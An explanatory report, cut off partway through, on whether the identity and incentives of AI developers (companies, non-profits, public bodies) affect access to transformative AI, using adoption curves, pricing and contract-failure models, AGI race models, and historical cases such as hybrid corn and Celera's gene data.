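# How the identity and incentives of AI developers shape who gets transformative AI, how fast, and with what early effects

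## What does it mean to ask whether the developer's identity matters?

Private companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build most of the leading artificial intelligence systems. Universities, non-profits and governments also build AI, but they have different sources of money and answer to different people. If AI becomes as important as many of its developers expect, it may matter which kind of organisation develops such systems first. A company might sell the technology to anyone who can pay, a government might keep it for its own agencies, and a non-profit might give it away or might never raise enough money to serve many people.

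Some writers already assume that the developer's identity matters. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for separating AI research from the profit motive, and proposes turning the core AI laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profits. It cites research suggesting that such organisations are more likely than shareholder-owned corporations to meet people's real needs. This is a causal claim that changing the owner changes the results. It might be right, but testing it requires careful definitions of "AI", "spread" and "owner".

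### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
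- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

"Transformative AI" is a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. A system that is excellent at designing experiments but poor at everything else could still be transformative.

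The definition of transformative AI is harder to meet than it sounds. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. A technology can create large companies and permanently change office work while falling far short of the industrial revolution. The definition is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to that revolution.

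According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal count AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1% a year, productivity would double in about 70 years at the historical rate, 23 years at 3% and 14 years at 5%.

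Both the historical comparison and the productivity test depend on a model's effects, so nobody can certify a model as transformative on the day of its release. This report therefore treats today's frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) as evidence about transformative AI, without assuming that they are transformative themselves. Their developers already make the relevant decisions about whom to serve, what to charge, and whether to publish. But a system that could do most paid work would attract far more money and government attention than a chatbot does, and developers might behave quite differently with such a system than they do with chatbots.

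### Building it, having access to it, using it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology after its invention. With AI, the word covers three things that people often confuse: the ability to build a comparable model, access to a model someone else has built, and actual use.

The history of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, shows how the ability to build a model can spread separately from access to it. OpenAI offered hosted access, meaning that customers sent requests to the model through a programming interface but never received its weights, the trained numbers that make it work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how this closed access prompted parallel efforts elsewhere, including an attempt by EleutherAI, an independent research collective, to reproduce a model of similar ability. Withholding the weights therefore encouraged others to learn to build models themselves.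 Publishing them would have let outsiders run and modify GPT-3 but would not have taught them how to train the next model.

The United States leads in frontier models and computing infrastructure, but not in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft (2026) ranked it 24th in the world for use in the second half of 2025, with 28.3% of working-age people using AI. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* (2026), which drew on newer Microsoft data, reports that the American figure had risen to 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026, placing the country 21st, compared with 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates.

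Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reported that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in that quarter, with 28.8% using it in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The gap had grown slightly since the first quarter, when the shares were 27.5% and 15.4%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

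These numbers call for some caution because Microsoft counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts as much as a programmer who works with one all day. The estimates also rely on data from Microsoft's own products. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust for device access but concede that relying on one company's users may bias the result. The figures are probably better for showing that leading in building AI doesn't always mean leading in using it than for deciding whether a country ranks 21st or 24th.

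### Organisational forms and motives

A developer's organisational form is its legal and ownership type. In a conventional company, shareholders own the business and have a claim on its profits. A non-profit may also earn a surplus and pay good salaries out of it, but it may not distribute that surplus to owners. Economists call this rule the non-distribution constraint. As a result, a non-profit cannot raise money by selling shares in its future profits.

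A public benefit corporation is closer to an ordinary company than its name suggests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, it is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the corporation's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

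Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty (for a listed corporation, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less). The people the public benefit is meant to help cannot sue on that ground. The law requires the corporation to report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders. A later section discusses how much difference the form makes at particular AI companies.

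Universities are usually non-profits or public institutions, but they belong in a separate category because they reward researchers for publishing. A state body, such as a national laboratory or a defence agency, spends public money and answers to a government.

None of this determines what an organisation wants. The founders of a company may care more about a mission than about dividends, and a non-profit's managers may care about growth or prestige. A state may build AI to serve its citizens or to gain an advantage over other states, and if it wants the advantage, it has good reason to share nothing.

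Legal scholars do not even agree on whether the absence of shareholders makes an organisation run better or worse. *Agents Without Principals* warns that without shareholders demanding profits, a non-profit can relax into inefficiencies that cost its patrons more than the profits would have. Hwang and Lund (2025) studied non-profit enterprise and found prolonged economic success instead. If both are right about some non-profits, then knowing the form of an AI developer tells us less than the advocates of any one form tend to assume. (Theory does have more definite things to say about pricing, which the next section takes up.)

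### The adoption curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users run out. Plotted over time, the share of users traces an S. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted one such curve, the logistic, to the spread of hybrid seed corn across the United States:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of people using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that this fraction approaches, r is how fast it climbs, and t0 is the date when it reaches half the ceiling. If a technology starts two years earlier and spreads at the same speed, t0 also comes two years earlier.

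The speed r determines how long use takes to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. This takes about 4.4/r years, which is 8.8 years if r is 0.5 and 4.4 years if r is 1. The term e^(-r(t - t0)) equals 9 at 10% of the ceiling and 1/9 at 90%. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so use passes the 10% mark 2.2/r years before t0 and the 90% mark 2.2/r years after it.

A developer could change any of the three numbers. It can bring the starting date forward by investing early or by releasing a finished model instead of holding it back. It can raise the speed by cutting the price, making the product easier to use or improving it in more languages. The ceiling depends on who can ever become a user, so a developer can lower it by refusing to serve some countries or by charging a price that many people will never be able to pay.

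These effects can work in opposite directions. For example, developer A might bring its technology to 10% of the ceiling in year 0 and then spread it at r = 0.5, while developer B reaches 10% in year 2 but spreads its version at r = 1. If the ceilings are equal, A leads until year 4, when both are at about 45% of the ceiling. B leads after that and reaches 90% in year 6.4, compared with year 8.8 for A. Which developer spreads the technology faster therefore depends on the year in which they are compared. But if B's prices limit its ceiling to 50% of the population while A's is 80%, B never catches up.

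The spread of hybrid corn gives a rough idea of what developers control. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced much of the delay to the suppliers. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first where they expected the largest profits. Public agricultural experiment stations also mattered. Those in Minnesota and Wisconsin began research early and contributed more than expected from the size of their states' corn crops, while most southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s.

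After the first few years, hybrid seed was rarely scarce, and the speed of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain by switching. Gains to farmers also explained much of the variation in the share of acreage eventually planted with hybrids. That share was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt, but only about 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where hybrids were often unprofitable.

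The developers of hybrid corn, both private and public, mostly influenced when adoption started. AI could well be different, because the developer of a hosted model sets its price and can refuse customers. That gives the developer more influence over the speed and ceiling of adoption, at least until rivals offer something similar.

Griliches later had a reservation about his own logistic curve that also applies to AI. The curve treats adoption as a function of time, as though time itself caused it. He had also explored a model in which adoption depended on profitability, driven by improving quality and falling price. Frontier models improve within months, so the growth rate r and the ceiling K are unlikely to stay constant long enough to measure precisely. The curve is best used here to specify which kind of change someone has in mind.

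### Only one history

Saying that a developer's identity caused something means that things would have gone differently with another developer in its place. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so observers can only compare different developers in different situations. Those cases differ in the developer's form, but also in the money available, the strength of competition, the law and the technology itself.

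OpenAI shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of a developer's legal form. It began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it moved activities into a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped profit. *Pathways to AGI* proposes this change as a key step towards mass products, and notes that few funders could pay for research on that scale without revenue. But an organisation that expects to need enormous amounts of computing power has a reason to adopt a form that attracts investors, so OpenAI's ambition may have produced both the new form and the mass products. The technology and OpenAI's rivals were also improving anyway, so comparing OpenAI before and after 2019 doesn't by itself show how much the new form contributed.

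This is a selection effect, in which a comparison misleads because different kinds of developer end up in different situations. It can make any kind of developer look better than it is. If companies attempt the most expensive models, they will seem to be better at building them. If non-profits and universities mostly train smaller models, they will seem more generous about publishing, though they may just have less to lose by it. Developers' stated reasons don't resolve the problem either. OpenAI defended hosted access as a way to respond to misuse, since a developer cannot easily change who has access after publishing the weights. But hosted access also makes customers harder for competitors to win away once they have built their products around it, so a safety-minded non-profit and a profit-seeking company could both have chosen it.

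Even a visible jump in AI use is hard to attribute to a particular cause. Misra and colleagues detected sharp increases after major product launches, such as that of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. This is decent evidence that what developers do affects how many people use AI. But DeepSeek offered a free chatbot, published its weights and received a burst of worldwide news coverage. The jump alone isn't enough to tell which of these mattered, or whether a public laboratory doing the same would have been less successful.

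Griliches faced a similar puzzle in explaining why farmers in some parts of the United States adopted hybrid corn slowly. Poor corn land and poor people usually went together, so the cause could have been the farmers' poverty or the low returns from hybrids. To separate the two, he looked at the western edge of the Corn Belt, where the corn was poor but the farmers were not especially poor. Adoption was slow there too, which suggested that low returns were the cause.

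Similarly, a good comparison of AI developers would compare a company with a non-profit or public body that had a model of similar ability at about the same date, faced similar laws and competition, and held similar beliefs about the model's dangers. Real cases will meet only some of these conditions.

Whether to hold money constant is a harder question, because a developer's budget depends partly on its form. A company can sell shares, unlike a non-profit, so comparing the two with equal budgets leaves out one of the main ways form could matter. That comparison shows only what each would do with the same resources, which is useful to a government deciding whether to fund a public laboratory. A comparison meant to show what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its original form should let the budgets differ.

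The answer also depends on how many developers the imagined change covers. If only one company had been a non-profit, its competitors might have released much the same products a few months later. There would have been no such competitors if every leading developer had been a non-profit. Developers may also resemble one another more than their legal forms suggest. *Pathways to AGI* offers the hypothesis that laboratories' habits converge when the same small group of employees circulates among them. If so, comparing today's developers would understate the difference that another kind of organisation might make.

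## What does economic theory predict about companies, non-profits and public bodies?

Selection effects make real developers hard to compare. An economist can easily avoid them in theory by assuming that a company, a non-profit and a public body have the same AI model and the same potential users, and differ only in what they are trying to achieve.

### One model, three developers

Suppose that an AI model costs 1,200 to develop and 20 per user to run, mostly for computing power. The number of users depends on the price:

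Q = 100 - P

Here P is the price and Q is the number of people who pay it. Nobody buys at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 adds one user.

A company with no rivals that charges everyone the same price, P, makes a profit of (P - 20)(100 - P) - 1,200. Profit is highest at a price of 60, halfway between 20, where the company earns nothing on each user, and 100, where it has no users. At 60, it serves 40 people and earns 40 on each, or 1,600 in total, which leaves 400 after the 1,200 development cost.

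A non-profit that wants as many users as possible can lower its price until it just covers its costs. At a price of 40, it serves 60 people and earns 20 on each after the cost of running the model, which covers the 1,200 development cost. If taxpayers pay the 1,200 instead, a public body can charge 20, just enough to run the model, and serve 80 people.

| Developer | Price | Users | Developer's surplus | Users' gain | Total |
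|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-price monopolist | 60 | 40 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Break-even non-profit | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Public body pricing at cost | 20 | 80 | -1,200 | 3,200 | 2,000 |

Each user gains the difference between the most they would have paid and the actual price. Added up over all users, this gain is 600 higher under the non-profit than under the monopolist, and another 200 higher under the public body. But taxes do some damage, for example by discouraging work. If raising 1 in tax costs the economy more than about 1.17, the non-profit produces a larger total benefit than the public body, though it still serves fewer people.

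The public body could also make the model free. It would then reach all 100 people, but the subsidy would rise to 3,200 and the total benefit would fall to 1,800, because the last 20 users each value the model at less than the 20 it costs to serve them. This calculation assumes that what people will pay measures how much they benefit. That is doubtful for something as general as AI, since a student with little money might benefit more than a wealthy person who pays 90.

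The example also assumes that the non-profit wants to serve as many people as possible, which the non-distribution constraint does not require. The non-profit could charge 60 like the monopolist, serve 40 people and spend the remaining 400 on nicer offices, higher salaries or more research. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, assume that a non-profit's founder takes the surplus in roughly this way. In their basic model, non-profits charge more than companies because buyers expect better quality from them. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that altruistic founders, or founders who hope to attract donors, might charge less. The low price in the example therefore comes from the non-profit's aims, and its legal form only removes one reason to charge more.

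### What changes the ranking

The non-profit loses its advantage if it cannot afford enough computing power. Suppose it can serve only 30 people. Each must pay 40 towards development on top of the 20 it costs to serve them, so the non-profit has to charge 60, the same as the monopolist. At that price, 40 people want the model but only 30 can have it. Such a shortage is plausible because AI companies have needed enormous amounts of capital, and a non-profit cannot raise it by selling shares.

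A company can reach more people without caring less about profit. If it could charge each person the most that person would pay, it would serve all 80 people willing to pay at least 20. The public body would serve the same number, and the total benefit would be 2,000 in both cases. But the company would keep all of that benefit, and its users would be no better off than if the model did not exist.

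No developer knows its users that well. A more realistic option is to sell premium and basic versions. If the company can stop people who would pay for the premium version from choosing the basic one, its most profitable prices are about 73 and 47. It then serves about 53 people instead of 40, and its profit rises from 400 to about 933.

Advertising has a similar effect. If advertisers pay 30 for each user, the company earns 10 more than each user costs to serve, before charging users anything. Its most profitable price falls from 60 to 45, and the number of users rises from 40 to 55, assuming the adverts don't put people off. This effect has little to do with organisational form. A non-profit that sold the same advertising could break even at a price of about 2.3 and serve almost 98 people, though it might refuse to sell advertising on principle. Advertising also gives any developer a reason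 to keep people using a product for longer than is good for them.

Rivals also push the price down, but they can leave a developer unable to recover its costs. Suppose a second company offers an identical model, and each company chooses how many people to serve, taking the other's number as given. The price falls to about 47 and the two companies serve 53 people between them. Each earns about 711 before development costs, so neither can recover 1,200. If the second company could copy the model for 600, it would make a small profit while the first lost almost 500. A company that expected this might never build the model. If the two competed harder on price, they might both charge 20 and serve 80 people between them. Investors would then bear the development cost, as taxpayers do for the public body.

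Competition can lead to too much investment as well as too little. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI companies as competing in a market where the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, companies invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify, because part of what each hopes to win would otherwise have gone to its rivals. Such companies may cause a technology to start spreading sooner, but by spending more than a public planner would have accepted.

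Companies may also charge low prices early on because early users can raise later profits. A product has network effects if each user makes it more valuable to the others, for instance because they share tools built around it. A developer may also be able to improve its model using data from its customers. If an early user adds 30 to the company's later profits, the company charges 45, just as it would with 30 of advertising income.

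The low price may not last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies competing in very advanced AI. In some simulations, the leader learned from using AI widely and reinvested its gains, until a modest early lead became lasting dominance. In others, the technology spread and the follower caught up. The model covers whole economies and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so it only suggests what might happen with companies. But if a company's lead worked in the same way, the company could charge 45 while rivals were in the market and 60 once they had left.

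### Quality that buyers cannot check

The pricing example assumes that every developer offers an identical model. In practice, most users cannot tell whether a developer has tested its model properly, keeps their conversations private or quietly switches them to a version that is cheaper to run at busy times. Once customers have paid, a company can save money by cutting back on testing and privacy protection, or by switching them to the cheaper version.

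The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that such situations help to explain why non-profits exist. In what he called contract failure, people can't rely on a contract to get what they paid for because they can't check whether they received it. A non-profit's managers have less reason to cheat, since they can't take home the money they save.

Glaeser and Shleifer turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. The founder of an organisation collects the price first and chooses the quality, q, afterwards. Customers may well notice poor quality, but they cannot prove it in court. Providing quality costs money, written c(q). Falling short also costs the founder something other than money, such as a damaged reputation or a bad conscience, and this cost is b for each missing unit of quality. The founder of a company keeps every dollar saved, and so improves quality only until one more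 unit would cost b:

c'(q) = b

The founder of a non-profit can enjoy the savings only indirectly, through things like shorter hours or a better office. A dollar spent in this way is worth only d to the founder, where d is less than 1. The founder therefore improves quality until

c'(q) = b/d

For example, if c(q) is q²/2, b is 2 and d is 0.5, the company delivers a quality of 2 and the non-profit a quality of 4. The two founders have the same conscience and the same concern for their reputation, but the non-profit's founder gains less by cheating.

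Buyers who understand this will pay the non-profit more, so even a selfish founder may choose to start one. The choice depends on how much buyers care about hidden quality and how profitable the business is. Suppose buyers would pay 30 for the best quality, 5, and m less for each unit of quality below that. With the numbers above, the founder prefers a non-profit if m is more than 5.2. If buyers would pay 60 for the best quality, m has to be more than 11.2. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable organisation is unlikely to be a non-profit. If they are right, founders will be less willing to choose the non-profit form as AI becomes more profitable.

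The argument fits privacy and honest advice much better than it fits catastrophic risks. Many customers care about both privacy and honest advice, and might pay more to a developer they trusted to provide them. But customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that is slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe, because most of the people harmed would not be customers. The founder of a non-profit may still cut fewer corners on safety, but the non-profit will not earn more by doing so.

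Buyers have other ways to protect themselves. Few people insist on a non-profit doctor, because it is fairly easy to get a second opinion, and diamond buyers can rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America (itself a non-profit). Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another one. Switching is much harder for a business that has built its software around one developer's model, and neither individuals nor businesses can see how carefully a developer tested its model. Independent testers could certify AI models much as the institute certifies diamonds, if developers gave them enough access.

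Non-profit status reassures people only if the founder can't collect the money, then turn the organisation into a company and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer considered American law fairly effective at preventing this, though they acknowledged some abuses among hospitals that converted. OpenAI began as a non-profit but created a profit-paying subsidiary in 2019, which raises doubts about how much starting as a non-profit constrains an AI developer.

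*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a law article, argues that contract failure explains non-profits that depend on donors but not those that depend on customers. Donors usually can't check what their money achieved. Glaeser and Shleifer partly agree, because they think the need for donations is probably the most important reason to choose the non-profit form. In their model, a general donation improves quality at a non-profit but not at a company, because the more a non-profit's founder already has to spend on comforts, the less tempting it is to cut corners to get more.

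But they also find that donations fall by a dollar for every dollar the non-profit earns elsewhere, because donors expect their gifts to make less difference. An AI non-profit that started selling subscriptions might therefore have no more money than before, at least until its sales exceeded the donations it had lost. The offset is probably less exact in practice, although Glaeser and Shleifer note that City Year, an American volunteering organisation, struggled to find private donors, apparently because it already received public money.

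*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to comparing how much managers at non-profits and for-profit companies would personally gain from cheating. That comparison could mislead because managers who gain little by cheating may also lose little when customers find out and leave. This would matter less for AI if customers never found out, but then it would also be hard to know whether the non-profit was behaving better.

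Even if non-profits cheat less, they may also be less efficient, as *Agents Without Principals* warned. SIOE, a society for the study of institutions and organisations, describes the non-profit form as a trade-off between these two effects. In the pricing example, if weak cost control raises the non-profit's running cost from 20 to 30 per user, its break-even price rises from 40 to 60. It then serves 40 people, the same number as the monopolist.

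### Should a government build AI or buy it?

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) found a similar trade-off between a government running a service itself and paying a company to run it. In their model, the manager of a service can look for ways to improve it and to cut costs, but some cost cuts damage quality in ways the contract does not cover. A private contractor keeps the savings from cutting costs and can negotiate a higher payment for improvements, so it has strong reasons to do both. A public employee needs the government's approval and receives only part of the reward, which weakens both incentives.

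The authors applied the model to prisons, where a contractor might save money by hiring less capable guards. Public provision does better when hidden cost-cutting would do serious harm and improvements matter relatively little. If improvements are important, or competition discourages contractors from making such cuts, contracting out does better.

AI has features of both cases. Skimping on safety tests could do great harm, and it would be hard to write a contract that specified every test a new kind of model might need. But a public laboratory that rarely found improvements would soon have an obsolete model. A government could divide the work by paying companies to develop models and employing its own staff to test them. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that governments that are bad at supervising contracts will tend to deal with non-profits.

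All of this assumes that the government wants what its citizens want. If a government wants to watch its citizens more closely, a loyal public laboratory may help it do so better than a company would, and citizens would be worse off.

### Racing

Theories about price and quality mostly apply once a developer has something to sell. Incentives during development could matter more if a carelessly built system might harm everyone.

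*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper by economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, models companies competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Work on speed improves its chance of winning, while work on safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

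The economists then kept the industry's total resources the same and divided them among more companies. Each company put a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI arrived sooner and was more likely to cause a catastrophe.

An example with ten equally strong companies shows why. Each has only a one in ten chance of building the first AGI, so another company will probably build it and the first company's safety work won't matter. But a little more speed could help it beat any of the other nine. A company without rivals has nobody to beat, and its safety work always matters because it will be the one to build the first AGI.

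The model also has a critical market size. With fewer companies than this, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the risk. With more, AGI becomes so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value, yet companies still race. As Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

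Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the winner gains 15 and that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 100, no matter who built it. A company with no rivals would expect to gain 15 and lose 20 by building AGI, so it would rather not build it. If four other companies are going to build AGI anyway, the company expects to lose 20 whether or not it joins them. Joining on equal terms gives it a one in five chance of winning 15, which is worth 3 on average, so it would join and reduce its expected loss to 17.

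The critical size also determines whether extra money makes the race safer. Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few companies, it also lowers the risk, because they spend some of the money on safety, but with many companies it raises the risk. To find out which case describes today's industry, we would need to estimate the value of winning and the danger, and experts disagree widely about both.

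### Would a non-profit or a state race too?

The companies in the Chicago model want to win, but not necessarily for money. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries instead of companies. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

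Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 - x, which is worth (0.5 - x)(A - B). The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where each prefers to accelerate whatever the other does, if

(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, so the advantage from accelerating alone is 18. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and expect 60 each, although they would have expected 70 each if both had been cautious. If c is 25, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious will be cautious too, because accelerating would give it 63 instead of 70. But it will accelerate if it expects its rival to, so the countries still need a way to check on each other.

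Profit does not appear in this inequality. If a non-profit replaced one of the countries, its behaviour would depend on how much it minded coming second. A non-profit that trusted its rival to use AGI well might regard A and B as equal, in which case it would have no reason to hurry. One that believed it was the only responsible developer might see a larger gap between A and B than any company would, so its sincere concern about safety could give it a reason to race.

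States may care even more than companies about coming first, since they could gain military and geopolitical power as well as new markets. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for performance in a race to introduce a dangerous military technology. In its model, the race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Replacing companies with national laboratories could increase the danger if the laboratories treated AGI as a weapon.

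The Chicago and RAND models differ on whether a single cautious developer can help. In the RAND model, both sides incur the full cost c as soon as one of them accelerates, so a cautious public laboratory with a reckless rival only reduces its own chance of winning. In the Chicago model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project devoted to safety can help in some circumstances, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages companies to slow down. The project would have to be good enough for companies to treat it as a serious competitor. The Chicago model's assumption that risk depends on how each developer divides its resources seems more realistic than a fixed, all-or-nothing cost, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations of their RAND model.

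Commercial incentives come back in when the race lasts for many rounds. Abraham and colleagues suppose that AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and that both countries earn something from ordinary progress in the meantime. Each earns C if both are cautious, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country keeps to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

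((1 - p)/p) × ((0.5 - x)(A - B) - c) < C - F

With the earlier numbers and c at 10, the second bracket equals 8. If p is 0.8, caution is stable only if a developer gains more than 2 extra per round from it. If AGI is closer and p is only 0.5, the gain has to be more than 8. A company that makes money from each new model probably earns less by being cautious, so C - F would be negative and the condition would fail. A non-profit funded by grants has less need for a new product every few months, though it may need impressive results to keep its donors. This is perhaps the clearest way organisational form matters in the race models.

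*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps separate the effect of profit from the effect of competition. In its model, two companies keep improving a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance risks a disaster that ends all profits for both. If its rival has stopped, a company continues only while the percentage gain in profits from the next step is larger than the added risk. For example, if another month of work carried a 2% risk of disaster, the company would continue for a 3% gain in profits but stop if the gain fell to 1%.

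When two competing companies can each see immediately that the other has stopped developing the technology, they take it at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further. If they find out only after long delays, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both may race until disaster is certain.

In this model, even a purely for-profit monopoly would take no more risk than competing companies. But it would count only its own lost profits and ignore most of the harm to others. A non-profit or public body that took this harm into account would stop earlier. It would also make a better rival if others could easily see what it was doing and believed its promises to stop. An open public laboratory might meet these conditions, but a secret military one almost certainly would not.

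### Predictions to test

If aims and money matter more than legal form, non-profits and public bodies will charge less than companies for similar models only when they aim to maximise use and can afford the computing power. Those that have this aim but too little computing power will have waiting lists or usage limits, and those with other aims may charge as much as companies and spend the surplus on staff or research. Theory also predicts that companies will use cheaper versions and advertising to reach people who would not pay the full price, and will cut prices when rivals catch up. A price cut just after a rival's release would point to competition as the cause, while a cut that followed a change of ownership, when no new rival had appeared, would be better evidence that legal form matters.

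The theory of contract failure predicts that non-profits will differ from companies most in qualities such as privacy and thorough testing, and least in those that users can judge for themselves, such as speed and accuracy. The prediction will be hard to test, because researchers often cannot measure a quality that customers cannot prove in court. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that this is why some studies of hospitals had trouble finding differences in quality between non-profits and companies. Their predictions about money are easier to check. As AI becomes more profitable, more founders should start companies rather than non-profits, and donations to AI non-profits should shrink as those non-profits' sales grow.

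The race models suggest that all types of developer will cut back on safety when a close rival appears, and will be more willing to slow down if they can confirm that their rivals are slowing down too. If non-profits and public laboratories near the front of the race kept to their safety plans while companies under the same competitive pressure abandoned theirs, that would be evidence against this prediction.

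## What happened when earlier technologies had different kinds of developers?

A few episodes in the history of technology allow a nearly fair comparison between different kinds of developer. A company and a public project raced to sequence the same human genes, and for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals in the United States offer many of the same treatments. In other cases the owner stayed the same while the rules about who could use the technology changed, which helps separate the effect of ownership from the effect of exclusive rights.

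### Two years of exclusive rights over genes

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the entire sequence of human DNA, began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his new company, Celera, set out to do the same within three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its draft, while the public project continued until it was complete in April 2003.

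The public laboratories posted each DNA sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research, but banned them from passing it on. Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of its genes had to negotiate a licence.

Celera's rights over a gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too. People in the field knew in 2001 that the public project would sequence all of Celera's genes by 2003, but drug companies signed up anyway because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

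Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, asked whether these short-lived rights held back follow-on innovation, the research and products that others build on an earlier discovery. Celera had held these rights to 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes at some point. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 papers for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

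Those figures exaggerate the damage because Celera's genes were less promising on average. Part of the public project had targeted genes with known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease. To account for this, Williams followed each Celera gene over time and found that the number of new papers about it jumped in the first year after it became free to use.

She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Scientists were soon publishing as much each year about the second group as about the first, but their knowledge of the second group stayed roughly a year behind. Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

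Williams suggests that Celera's rights reduced research partly because companies often negotiated licences only after doing the research. If a diagnostic test is worth more than it costs to develop, Celera and the test's developer could both gain from a deal made beforehand. Suppose a test costs 10 to develop and will bring in 15. Before starting, the developer would refuse any licence fee above 5. Once it has spent the 10, it would pay almost 15 rather than abandon the test, so Celera could demand 8 and leave the developer with a loss of 3. A developer that expected this might never start.

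Many observers credit Celera's arrival with speeding up the public project, so Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without the company. By a rough calculation, even a small speed-up could have outweighed the harm. If Celera controlled 1,047 genes for one year and 635 for two, it restricted them for a total of about 2,300 gene-years. Getting all 27,882 genes one month sooner would save about as many. This calculation is very crude, because it treats every gene as equally valuable and every year of restriction as a year of research lost. But it shows how a company could slow research on everything it owned and still speed up the field as a whole.

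The result also doesn't hold for every kind of exclusive right. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications on human genes and found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later research or investment. One possible reason for the difference is that a patent application makes its contents public, whereas Celera's contracts restricted the data themselves.

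### The patents Bell had to share

The Bell System, owned by AT&T, dominated American telephone services in the 1950s. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1949 the US government sued to break up the system, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The Department of Defense lobbied against a break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence. A 1956 consent decree settled the case. It kept the company intact but required it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3% of all US patents then in force, free of charge.

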